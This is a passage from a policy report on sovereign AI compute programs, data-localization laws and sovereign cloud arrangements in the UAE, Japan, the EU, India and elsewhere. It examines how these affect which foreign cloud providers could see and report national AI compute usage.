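In March 2026, soon after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Cloud companies divide a region into separate "availability zones" so that one can take over if another fails, but the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 disrupted services and expected the recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon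 says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Services in the region were still disrupted in September.

The damage to working sites therefore hit the foreign-run part of the UAE's computing. A local company that moved its work from the damaged AWS region to one in Europe would have shifted hours from L to A, the compute rented abroad, while remaining an AWS customer. A company that switched to a local operator would have disappeared from AWS's records, so the war could have raised or lowered the UAE's visible share.

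Stargate UAE has no reported damage. Iran's armed forces threatened it in an April video that showed its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that this was the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Emirati officials had begun reviewing their AI infrastructure plans before the video, soon after Iran started attacking its Gulf neighbors. Sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September 11 Reuters story in The Straits Times, describe a plan for a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus, with air defenses and some buildings underground. They expected the first phase to continue with added protection. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or the schedule, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

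The schedule slipped, but the war may not be the reason. The promotional site UAE Preferred had earlier given a target of the third quarter of 2026. By June the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026. A delay of one quarter is small for a project of this size, and the Ajman data center that Epoch AI uses for comparison was running more than a year late.

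### Japan

Japan subsidizes existing Japanese cloud companies. In April 2024 the economy ministry, METI, approved up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million at the time) for five of them, including the telecoms company KDDI. The largest share, up to ¥50.1 billion, went to Sakura Internet, a hosting company in Osaka. The following month METI approved up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank. The companies must cover part of the cost themselves.

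Japan's program has put thousands of GPUs into operation under Japanese companies. Sakura Internet installed its first 2,000 in 2024 and planned to have about 10,000 by around the end of 2027. SoftBank said in July 2025 that its platform had passed 10,000 GPUs, more than 4,000 of them Blackwells, though it uses some of its chips to develop its own models. Both companies' totals for late 2026 are probably higher.

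The customers are ordinary businesses, researchers and AI developers, and Japanese companies hold the customer list. Nvidia sold the chips but has no reason to know who rents them by the hour. Japan's program is the most direct substitute for foreign cloud services among those covered here, because Sakura Internet sells much the same product as AWS to much the same buyers.

Foreign companies are also building in Japan. In January 2024 AWS announced plans to invest ¥2.26 trillion there by 2027, about twenty times the ¥114.6 billion in METI's two rounds. AWS's figure covers all kinds of cloud computing and some running costs, so the ratio for AI chips is likely smaller. The subsidies total well under a billion dollars, which is modest for one of the two biggest spenders in the index, so most of Japan's disclosed total probably belongs to other or later projects.

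### The European Union

The EU's AI Factories are mostly publicly owned supercomputers with support staff for companies and researchers. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing program, had selected 19 of them by October 2025, and they are at very different stages. The largest working machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. 1HealthAI, another of the 19, is still in development.

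Public research centers run these machines and decide who may use them. Companies, especially small ones, can get time for AI work, often for free, alongside academic researchers. The foreign suppliers of the hardware have no customer list, so almost all of this use belongs in O and would be missing from provider reports.

The planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each under the European Commission's 2025 plan. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to the Xinhua report "EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team". If both figures still hold, the seven would have 700,000 chips at about €43,000 each, including buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, equivalent to about 100,000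 GB300s, at $7.6 billion, or $76,000 each. So either the gigafactories will have fewer or cheaper chips than planned, or €30 billion isn't the full cost.

As of November, the gigafactories were only planned and had no chips installed. Public money is supposed to bring in private investors, who might well want to sell capacity to customers. Who would control the customer relationships depends on which companies end up running the sites, and on whether EU rules on cloud ownership exclude American companies.

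### India

India now has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and added four infrastructure programs in the first half of 2026. Its main effort to supply computing, the IndiaAI Mission, began in 2024 with a target of 10,000 GPUs. The government signs up cloud companies, lists the chips they offer, and pays part of the rental price for approved users, including startups, researchers, students and public bodies. It does not own most of the GPUs.

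By late 2025 the Indian government said that companies had made about 38,000 GPUs available, nearly four times the original target, at an average subsidized price of around ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. "Available" means that providers had committed the chips to the program, not necessarily that all of them were installed and in use. Providers might also rent the same chips to other customers when no subsidized user needs them.

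Most of the providers are Indian companies such as Yotta, E2E Networks and Tata Communications. They have the rental records, and the government knows which applicants it approved, so India could compile a good list of subsidized users for a state declaration. An inspector relying on AWS, Microsoft and Google would not see these rentals.

American companies' plans in India are much bigger than the government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) for everything, including models, training and startups. In October 2025, Google alone announced a plan to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. As in Japan, O and L are growing together, and the foreign-run part has more funding.

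### Announced capacity against working capacity

| Program | Announced | Working | Operator | Would a foreign company hold the customer list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | Over 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | In service at least in part | Oracle | Yes |
| Stargate UAE | About 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028 | None on November 23, 2026, by estimate | OpenAI and Oracle | Yes |
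| Japan's subsidized clouds | About 10,000 GPUs at Sakura Internet by the end of 2027 | 2,000 at Sakura Internet in 2024; over 10,000 at SoftBank in 2025 | Japanese companies | No |
| EU AI Factories | 19 sites | JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips, and smaller systems | Public research centers | No |
| EU gigafactories | Seven sites, about €30 billion | None | Open | Depends on the operator |
| IndiaAI Mission | 10,000 GPUs at first | About 38,000 on offer in late 2025 | Mostly Indian companies | Mostly no |

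American companies would operate Stargate UAE, the largest announced project by number of chips. The systems already running that foreign companies can't report on have thousands or tens of thousands of chips each. That is enough to matter to a medium-sized country's total, but for now it is far less than the headline figures for sovereign AI suggest.

This could change quickly if the gigafactories open under European operators. It also depends on how many announced projects survive setbacks like those Richardson and colleagues recorded.

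### What a public cluster displaces

Suppose a country uses 100 units of compute, of which foreign companies would report 80. If the government opens a public cluster that supplies 20 units, the effect on provider reports depends on what the cluster's users would have done without it.

| Without the cluster, its users would have | Reported | Total | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cluster opens | 80 | 100 | 80% |
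| Gone without the computing | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| Rented from a domestic company | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Rented from a foreign company | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Half rented from a foreign company, half gone without | 70 | 110 | 64% |

Under the displacement test, a cluster reduces the hours in the reports only when its users would otherwise have rented from a foreign company. Like Brazil's hypothetical state-owned site, the cluster may still lower the visible share without displacing anyone. In the example, the share falls by 13 points this way, compared with 20 when every user leaves a foreign provider.

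In symbols, let H be the hours that the public cluster supplies, f the fraction of them that would otherwise have appeared in foreign providers' reports, and s the fraction that replaces any earlier use, foreign or domestic. With R hours reported and D hours in total before the cluster opens, the new visible share is:

(R − f × H) / (D + (1 − s) × H)

H means hours used. A cluster that is idle half the time displaces at most half of its capacity. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026), a report by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, warns that sovereign AI may lead to "stranded or underused investment". The passage doesn't base this warning on measured use of national clusters. Both institutions list Amazon, Google and Microsoft among their donors but say that no donation influenced the findings.

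A South Korean project shows how hard f is to determine. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile operator, trained a language model called A.X K1 under a government program, using Nvidia H200 chips that it had bought itself. It started with 1,024 chips, ended with 1,536, and trained for about 73 days, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million accelerator-hours. Without the program, SK Telecom might have rented the chips from AWS, and all of those hours could then have appeared in a provider report. But it might instead have trained a smaller model or none, or bought chips anyway because it has its own data centers. Which of these would have happened can't be determined from its usage records.

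### Evidence on what users would have done

The most direct evidence of what a national cluster adds would come from asking its users where they ran their work before and what they would do if they lost access. The available surveys are less direct and cover companies' plans. SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026) cites a November 2025 Gartner survey of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe, in which 61 percent said they would shift toward local cloud providers because of geopolitics. It also cites an Accenture survey in which 62 percent of European organizations were seeking "sovereign solutions".

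These are large majorities, but they are weak evidence of displaced AI compute. The surveys covered intentions, and a company can shift toward a local provider without moving its AI work, for example by moving its email archive. A "sovereign solution" can also come from an American company. One of the article's lead authors runs a company that helps businesses build sovereign AI systems.

Figures in the same article suggest a long delay between intention and use. In a McKinsey survey of 300 executives, investors and officials, 71 percent called sovereign AI an "existential concern" or a "strategic imperative", but most organizations had no detailed strategy, plan or budget for it. McKinsey estimated that a migration takes three to four years. A company that decided in late 2025 to leave a foreign provider might finish in 2028 or 2029, so the surveys can be accurate even if foreign providers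 saw no effect by the end of 2026.

If an academic cluster has twice as many applicants as it can serve, the waiting list establishes that there is demand for free or cheap computing, but not that the applicants would have paid the full price elsewhere. India's average subsidized price is 75 cents an hour, a quarter of the $3 in the earlier example of the Brazilian firm. Some startups that rent 1,000 hours at 75 cents would rent 250 at $3, and others would rent none. A high rate of use doesn't establish demand at full price either, since a cluster can be full of work that exists only because of the subsidy.

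The rules on who may use a cluster are more helpful. Without free computing time on Helios or Adastra2, researchers seem more likely to have used another public machine, or to have done less, than to have rented thousands of chips from Microsoft. The African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town expects only about 100 users in its first year. The interim director of the university's AI initiative says lack of access to computing power has held African researchers back, which suggests much of their use will be new. For clusters of this kind, f is probably low.

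A partner in the Abu Dhabi cloud project describes it as a way to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. If the government would never have let that data leave, it couldn't have rented computing abroad for it, so the cloud displaces little or nothing in A. The cloud might replace domestic government servers with ones that Oracle runs, which would raise the visible share.

Displacement is most likely in Japan, where subsidized companies compete for commercial customers, and among the startups in India's program that could afford market prices. Even in these cases, a public program may lead to some foreign rentals later. For example, a startup that trains its first model on subsidized chips in Mumbai may need ten times as many chips a year later, when only a hyperscaler may be able to supply them.

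### Public money beside the hyperscalers' spending

In 2024 METI approved about ¥115 billion (roughly $750 million) in subsidies for AI cloud companies. That year, Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $52 billion in capital spending, and Amazon reported about $83 billion. METI's subsidies, payable over several years, equal about half a percent of the two companies' combined capital spending in 2024.

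The gap had widened by 2026. In February, Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. The EU's seven gigafactories would cost about €30 billion over several years, including private money, which is about as much as Amazon planned to spend in two months.

Only part of Amazon's and Google's spending buys AI chips for customers. Amazon also builds warehouses, Google uses much of its computing for its own products and models, and a large part of the spending is in the US. Still, if the two companies put only a tenth of their planned 2026 spending into AI capacity for foreign customers, it would exceed the entire gigafactory plan. Worldwide, public programs have been too small to offset the growth in what American companies can offer.

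The comparison can look quite different for a single country, because the hyperscalers don't build everywhere. A few hundred public accelerators could be a large share of the AI chips in a country where no foreign cloud company offers them. Such a country may rent all of its other compute abroad, so one modest purchase could noticeably lower the visible share that it rents.

Public clusters can also displace rented computing on the supply side, which surveys of users would miss. CNAS researchers wrote in 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing. When manufacturers can't meet demand, a chip sold to a public cluster is one that a cloud company can't buy and rent out. Foreign providers may then have slightly less capacity to sell, even if every user of the public cluster is new. The 35,000 chips that G42 may buy could have gone to Microsoft or Oracle,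 whose rentals would have appeared in provider reports. Most programs involve only tens of thousands of chips, so this effect is small so far, but diverting 700,000 chips to European gigafactories would be noticeable.

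## Data-localization laws and where rented servers must stand

A government can change where its companies and agencies do their computing, without buying chips, by passing a law on where certain data must be kept or who may handle it. Most of these laws are called data localization laws, but their effects on provider reports differ greatly, and many let the foreign cloud company remain the provider.

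### Four duties of increasing strength

Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on its customers' records, using accelerators that it rents from a US company in Virginia. Its own government could impose any of four duties:

| Duty | What the bank must do | Effect on D = O + L + A | Could a US company's local data center meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Keep a copy of the records at home | Almost none | Yes |
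| Storage | Keep the records permanently at home, though it may process them abroad | Some hours may move from A to L or O | Yes |
| Processing | Do the computing at home | Hours leave A for L or O | Yes |
| Operator | Use a company free of foreign control | Hours leave A and L for O | No |

Under a copy duty, the bank has to buy some disk space but can keep training in Virginia. A storage duty also allows training in Virginia, but sending large files back and forth gives the bank a reason to rent chips near its data. Under a processing duty, the bank has to move the training out of Virginia, but it can use the same US company's local data center, as the Brazilian firm did in the earlier example.

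That assumes the US company has suitable chips in the country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' census of six cloud companies found GPUs for rent in only 30 countries in October 2023. In most other countries, a processing duty would have pushed the bank toward a domestic operator or made it give up the project, even though the law didn't mention ownership.

Data-localization laws apply only to certain data. They rarely cover web pages, books and code, which developers mostly use to train large language models. The laws are more likely to affect a bank or hospital that adapts a model to its own records, or an employee who pastes a customer's file into a chatbot.

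### India and Indonesia

India imposes a copy duty on companies' electronic accounts and a storage duty on payment data. Since 2022, companies that keep their accounts electronically have had to back them up daily on servers in India. Under the central bank's 2018 rule, payment companies may process a domestic transaction abroad, but they must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner. An Indian payment company could therefore run a fraud model in Virginia if it finished with each batch of data within a day, but training a model on years of records would be difficult.

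A broader rule is pending. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets personal data leave the country by default, except to places the government restricts. Rules published in November 2025 also let the government designate large or sensitive data handlers as "significant data fiduciaries" and name categories of personal data that they must not send abroad. This power is scheduled to take effect in May 2027. It could require AI training and everyday model use involving the named data to take place in India, but how much computing it would affect depends on which data the government names. None of the three rules bars an American operator with servers in India.

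In Indonesia, Government Regulation 71 of 2019 requires public bodies to store and process their data in the country unless the necessary technology isn't available there. Most private companies may use servers abroad if Indonesian authorities can get access for supervision. Banks need permission from the financial regulator to place their systems abroad. A ministry that trains a model on its own records would have to do so in Indonesia, while an online retailer could rent servers in Singapore. AWS, Google and Microsoft all have data centers in Indonesia, so even the ministry could rent computing time from a foreign company.

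### How common the laws are

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, counted close to 100 data-localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023, more than half of them introduced since 2015. More than two-thirds required data to be stored and processed locally and barred it from leaving the country, which this report calls a processing duty. Such duties made up nine in ten measures in non-OECD countries, compared with a third in member countries.

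Growth in the number of data-localization measures had slowed by 2023. An earlier OECD count found 92 measures in 39 countries in 2021. The Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade policy, divides the 2023 total of 100 into 96 measures in force and four drafts. Excluding the drafts, the net increase since 2021 was only four. But the total depends heavily on the definition used, and ITIF counted 144 measures in 62 countries in 2021, up from 67 measures in 2017. Neither series covers the laws of the past three years.

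In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) found 124 measures and judged that over half were likely to hinder trade. Non-personal data includes much that is useful for training AI, such as readings from factory machines. The 124 measures include safeguards and open-data policies as well as restrictions, so the total doesn't continue the OECD's series of 92 and 96.

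The OECD groups data-localization rules by whether they cover copying, storage or processing, not by who controls the operator. Its counts therefore can't show whether rules on operator control, which undermine provider reports the most, are spreading.

### Evidence on trade and on where companies build

Economists have mostly measured how data-localization laws affect trade. Martina Ferracane and Erik van der Marel found that countries with tighter limits on moving data abroad imported fewer data-intensive services. They estimated that lifting the limits would raise services imports by about 5 percent on average. An OECD report from February 2025 combined a business survey with a model of world trade to estimate how data-flow rules and localization affect trade and GDP, according to ITIF's *Data Flow, Data Storage Prohibitions Could Have Sizeable Impact on Global GDP* (2025).

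Neither result can be converted directly into a change in the visible share. Trade statistics generally record a rental as an import when the customer buys from a company abroad, but not when it buys from that company's local subsidiary. If a Brazilian customer switches from renting a US company's servers in Virginia to renting from its subsidiary in São Paulo because of localization, measured imports can fall even though the customer still uses the same company. The studies also cover all kinds of services, most of which need few accelerators.

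Indonesia offers a rough test of whether data-localization laws make providers build. Until October 2019, a regulation required many private companies serving the public to use data centers in the country. AWS announced its Jakarta region in April 2019, while that rule was in force, and opened it in 2021. Microsoft announced its own region in February 2021, after the government had allowed most private companies to use servers abroad, so at least one large provider decided to build without the broad rule. Rules for banks and the public sector remained, however, so Microsoft's decision isn't clean evidence that localization had no effect. Faster service for local users and the size of the market are also plausible reasons to build.

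### SecNumCloud

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issues a security certification for cloud services called SecNumCloud. Version 3.2, introduced in 2022, requires a provider to have its head office in the EU and to keep customer data there. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24 percent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and such shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent. A French subsidiary wholly owned by Amazon therefore cannot qualify, wherever its servers are.

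Certification is voluntary for providers, and most private customers can ignore it. But the state's purchasing policy and a 2024 law on digital services make it a duty for operators by requiring central government bodies to protect especially sensitive data from access by foreign authorities when they use a commercial cloud. The requirement covers only data that is sensitive in a defined way, for instance because a leak could endanger public order, health or the work of the state.

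The French rules cover AI work that uses such data. A ministry that adapts a model to confidential case files would need a protected service, but a French startup training on web text could rent from Microsoft. The certificate also permits foreign technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, obtained it in December 2025 for a service built on Google's software. The hours S3NS's customers use belong in O because a French-controlled company runs the service.

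### The EU's four assurance levels

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on June 3, 2026, would extend part of this approach to the whole EU. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes it as scaling up ideas from national schemes, particularly SecNumCloud. The act would set four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies, with criteria in the Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives the Commission's estimate of how public-sector uses would divide among the levels.

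| Level | Estimated share of public-sector uses | Main conditions | Could a US-controlled company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | EU-established provider, with servers and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | Staff in the EU, an independent audit, safeguards against foreign access and shutdown | Yes, if it can prove the safeguards work |
| 3 | 9% | Staff who are EU citizens, no foreign control of the provider | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
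| 4 | 1% | No foreign control of the provider or of its software | No |

Levels 1 and 2 combine storage and processing duties, with some exceptions at the customer's request. The operator duty begins at level 3. The criteria don't cover hardware, so even a level 4 service could run on Nvidia chips.

To qualify for the narrow exception at level 3, a country would need, among other things, adequate data protection, an open market for EU cloud services and no power to make a provider cut off its customers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said US companies would find level 3 very difficult for now because of the CLOUD Act, the American law on access to data that US providers hold.

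The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require at least level 1 for every public body. Governments would assess which activities help preserve public order and assign those to levels 2 to 4. Buyers could seek an exemption if no suitable service exists, if earlier tenders failed or if the cost is disproportionate. A buyer that needs a very large cluster of recent accelerators might well find that no suitable service exists.

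The proposal places no such duty on private companies. Those in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health care may make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so and to reduce the risks they find. The preferred option in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) includes measures for private companies in these sectors, so an extension is a real possibility. Such an extension would affect the visible share more than the present rules for public bodies, because businesses probably use far more AI compute.

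The sovereignty rules cover cloud services but not the AI system or its underlying model, according to Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU Tech Sovereignty Package*. They would apply to a ministry renting accelerators to adapt a model, but not to a company training one for sale. From level 2 upward, AI systems that foreign companies operate may not train on data generated by using the service. Irion and Warso (2026) point out in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a critique for the think tank Open Future, that this wording doesn't explicitly protect all customer data. It also leaves providers room to train on customer data inside the EU.

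As a rough calculation, suppose public bodies use 20 of every 100 units of an EU country's AI compute, and foreign companies run 70 percent of that, or 14 units. The 20 is an assumption, and the 70 percent is based on the Commission's estimate that three non-EU hyperscalers have over 70 percent of Europe's whole cloud market. If levels 3 and 4 cover 10 percent of the hours, 1.4 units move to European operators. If public buyers also avoid American companies at level 2, 4.2 units move.

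The division among levels is a weak basis for more exact estimates, because the Commission derived it from discussions with three public authorities and counted uses rather than the amount of computing. One defense ministry training its own model could use more accelerator-hours than thousands of municipal document systems.

Irion and Warso expect the act to preserve the status quo, partly because level 2 leaves room for American companies' "sovereign" products. The Commission's forecasts lend some support to this view. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. The target for 2035 is 30 percent, but Agence Europe reports that the Commission's most optimistic scenario reaches only 17 percent. Preserving the status quo would help provider reporting, since most hours would remain with companies that could file reports.

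The act might still keep some of those hours out of the reports. At levels 1 to 3, customer data must stay in the EU unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Customer data includes metadata and telemetry, the automatic records of how a service runs, and the guidance for auditors also mentions logs of who used a service and when. At level 2, an American-controlled provider must show that no foreign government can access customer data. Suppose a French ministry uses 50,000 accelerator-hours on Microsoft's servers in Paris. If the ministry's usage records count as customer data, Microsoft might break the rules by reporting those hours to the US Commerce Department.

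On a narrower reading, the invoice total is Microsoft's own business record, and the company could report it without revealing anything the ministry stored. The text doesn't settle which reading is right. On the broader reading, vL, the reported fraction of local foreign-run hours, would fall even though L had not changed. EU lawmakers could avoid this by adding an exception for an agreed international inspection scheme.

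The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act was still legislation in progress on November 18, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month that members of the European Parliament were still setting out what they wanted from it. The first risk assessments would be due a year after the act entered into force, and an agency that had to change providers would then have up to twelve months to do so. If the act took effect in mid-2027, the first moves could continue until mid-2029.

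### American pressure against localization

The US government has long opposed data localization, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposed World Trade Organization rules against it. The Trump administration resumed the opposition, and in February 2025 the president ordered officials to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign rules that burden American technology companies, including limits on cross-border data flows.

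Several US trade partners have committed to easing data transfers. In a July 2025 joint statement, Indonesia agreed to recognize American data protection as adequate, which would give companies certainty that they could transfer personal data to the US. The two countries signed a fuller trade agreement in February 2026. South Korea promised in November 2025 to facilitate transfers of personal, location and reinsurance data. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the State Department had told its diplomats to lobby against foreign data-sovereignty laws, arguing that they would raise costs and limit AI and cloud services.

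These promises came while the US was threatening or imposing high tariffs. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of those tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling weakened the American position, although the president can impose tariffs under other laws.

American pressure is likely to be more effective against processing duties on private companies than against operator duties on public bodies. The digital trade chapter of the US agreement with Mexico and Canada bans most requirements to use local computing facilities but exempts government procurement, and France's rules and the EU proposal work mainly through procurement. If other agreements follow that pattern, diplomacy could keep some hours in A that would otherwise move to L, but L would still lose some public-sector work to O.

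The EU proposal also faces direct opposition. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA, an American technology trade association. The Parliament's researchers also note growing US pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. If the EU gives way, the easiest concession may be to approve the US under the level 3 exception. The operator duty would then apply only at level 4, which covers about 1 percent of public-sector uses.

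Some governments pursue sovereignty without excluding foreign operators. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, contrasts the EU with Malaysia, which hosts both AWS and Alibaba so that neither the US nor China can easily cut it off. The hours Malaysian customers rent from both companies would be in L, but a scheme that only American companies joined would miss the hours rented from Alibaba.

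### Data embassies and India's tax offer

A data embassy is a data center in one country that operates partly under another country's law. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep backups of essential state records there, with protections similar to those of a diplomatic mission. This arrangement can suit a government that wants legal control of its data but accepts having the machines abroad.

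In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, which proposed three kinds of hub. A "private hub" would be for a foreign government's exclusive use, under that government's law. In an "extended hub", an approved operator would run the data center under a foreign state's law. A "virtual hub" would let a provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state.

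The draft could keep some computing in A that localization would otherwise move back to the customer's country. If India accepted a Saudi hub as equivalent to Indian territory, an Indian bank could rent from an American operator there, and the operator could report the hours. If a government ran a private hub for itself, no foreign company would be there to report its use. Such a hub would also complicate state declarations. Saudi Arabia might omit it because another state's law applied inside, and the other state might omit it because the machines were on Saudi soil. An inspection agreement would have to specify which of the two states must declare each hub.

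To attract computing from around the world, India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from serving customers worldwide through data centers in India. A related Indian company that provides the data-center services can use a standard profit margin of 15 percent on costs for tax purposes, which reduces the risk of disputes. A Kenyan firm that rents servers at Google's planned site in Visakhapatnam would add to Kenya's A, and Google would record the firm as its customer.

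To qualify, a foreign company must serve its Indian customers through an Indian reseller. The customers' computing hours would still run on American-operated machines and belong in India's L, but the American company might have only the reseller in its records. If the reseller is the company's subsidiary, a reporting rule could require it to pass on the customers' names. An independent Indian reseller would be harder for a US rule to reach, particularly now that President Trump has revoked the order that explicitly covered foreign resellers.

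## Sovereign cloud services and what the foreign provider can still see

A French company that must keep its computing in France can rent from an ordinary Microsoft data center near Paris, from a French company that runs Microsoft's software, or from a provider with no American owner. The data stays in France in all three cases, but Microsoft has very different records in each. The choice therefore affects vL, the fraction of local foreign-run hours that would appear in a provider report.

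Most sovereign cloud promises concern the files, prompts and models that customers put on the machines. A report from the provider needs only the usage data in the billing records.

### An ordinary region with residency promises

In the weakest design, the US company offers a local data center and promises to keep the customer's data in the region. For example, Microsoft's "EU Data Boundary", completed in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data within the EU and EFTA countries. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, described the boundary under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

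The contract can be local too. Google has moved French customers to contracts with Google Cloud France SARL, whose address and tax number now appear on their invoices. But the records may also be held outside France. AWS's *Design approach*, a technical paper on its sovereign cloud, says that ordinary AWS regions are isolated from each other with a few exceptions, including billing and account management. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* says that these ordinary regions all rely on management systems in the United States. A firm can rent chips in both Paris and Virginia from one account, and AWS can total the hours it uses across the two.

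Some customers add encryption that the US company can't undo. S3NS, the Thales subsidiary, sells a service called CRYPT3NS that keeps the encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure while the customer's work runs in Google's ordinary regions in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Cloud Landscape's *S3NS (Thales Trusted Cloud)*. Google still runs the machines and presumably still meters them, so the encryption protects the content but doesn't hide how many hours of computing the customer uses.

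### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

In January 2026 AWS opened a separate cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, with its own billing, accounts and identity system. Existing AWS customers have to open a new account to use it. Only AWS employees who live in the EU control its daily operations, and AWS is gradually restricting those jobs to EU citizens.

Four German companies make up the service. One employs the operating staff, one owns and runs the infrastructure, one holds the security certificates, and the fourth is their parent. Amazon owns all of the parent, as european.cloud (2026) found in a German company database. According to AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers in the EU contract with Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL in Luxembourg, as ordinary AWS customers in the region do, rather than with any of the four German companies.

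AWS promises to keep customers' content in the EU unless they decide otherwise, along with the metadata they create, such as permissions and resource labels. Other data may leave, and AWS gives the example of internal system metrics, which its global teams use to manage capacity and monitor performance. Amazon's American staff can therefore probably tell how busy the accelerators are, but perhaps not who is using them. A usage total for the whole region is of little use in checking one country's declaration, because customers from Germany, the Netherlands and elsewhere share the machines.

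Billing records would contain the names, but AWS doesn't list these records among its examples for either category. Amazon must receive at least some financial totals. The German parent company keeps the revenue, according to Techzine's *Is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud sovereign enough*, but Amazon still counts it in its quarterly and annual figures.

The US customer-identification rule proposed in 2024 would probably not cover this cloud, because a foreign subsidiary owns the machines. Amazon could then get the information but would have no duty to report it. An international agreement could instead put the duty on the Luxembourg company and let inspectors read the reports inside the EU. This would avoid sending customer records to the US government, which many of these customers are paying to prevent.

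AWS's global teams still develop the software. If relations with the US broke down, the German company would keep running but be "starved" of updates and support, according to european.cloud.

### American software run by a local company

S3NS sells a version of Google's cloud called PREMI3NS from data centers in France. Google supplies the software, and S3NS operates the machines. Google Cloud says that in the general design, which it calls Google Cloud Dedicated, the partner's own cloud does the billing and consumption is not visible in Google's console. The partner also has exclusive control of identity management. Google therefore has neither a list of the customers nor a record of their usage.

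Google still sends updates, but S3NS intercepts each one and moves it to a "quarantine" environment with no customer data. There, S3NS opens the code, runs security checks and compares the new version's behavior with the old one's before deciding whether to install it. Google's updates change about five million system components a year, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*.

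Google could write software that reports accelerator-hours back to it, but S3NS reviews and approves what enters and leaves the system, so it would have to consent to such a report. Google may also learn the total hours through the license contract if it charges S3NS by use, though probably without customers' names. Neither company has published the contract's payment terms.

The French companies Orange and Capgemini created Bleu to do much the same with Microsoft's software. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft has no stake in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. In Germany, the software company SAP set up Delos Cloud to offer Microsoft's products to public bodies. Delos and Microsoft probably divide the work in a similar way, in which case Delos would hold the customer records.

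### Disconnected systems and domestic providers

A customer can also install an American company's cloud system in its own building and cut the connection to the outside. Google sells "air-gapped" systems of this kind that include AI, and a Google representative told the French inquiry that they were popular in defense and financial services. Microsoft also offers fully disconnected installations that can run AI models. The seller knows what it delivered but has no live record of use. If it installed 1,000 accelerators, it would know that the customer could use at most 720,000 accelerator-hours in a thirty-day month, but not how many the customer actually used.

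Machines installed on a customer's premises may still be connected to the provider. AWS manages Outposts and Dedicated Local Zones even when they are in a customer's own data center, and it can probably see their usage records about as well as those of the region they belong to. An inspector who classified every server in a ministry's building as domestic would therefore misclassify these systems.

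With a wholly domestic provider, no American company is involved in the rental. Customers of the French company Scaleway rent GPUs through a Scaleway account and pay by the minute, according to Scaleway's *GPU Instances*. Cloud Temple, another French provider, rents Nvidia GPUs on SecNumCloud-certified infrastructure.

However, a provider counts as domestic only in its own country. If a Belgian company rents from Scaleway in Paris, the hours count toward Belgium's A, the compute it rents abroad. A French reporting duty would cover those hours, but a scheme limited to American companies would not. Such cases could become common in the EU, where governments often describe any European provider as sovereign.

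### Who holds which records

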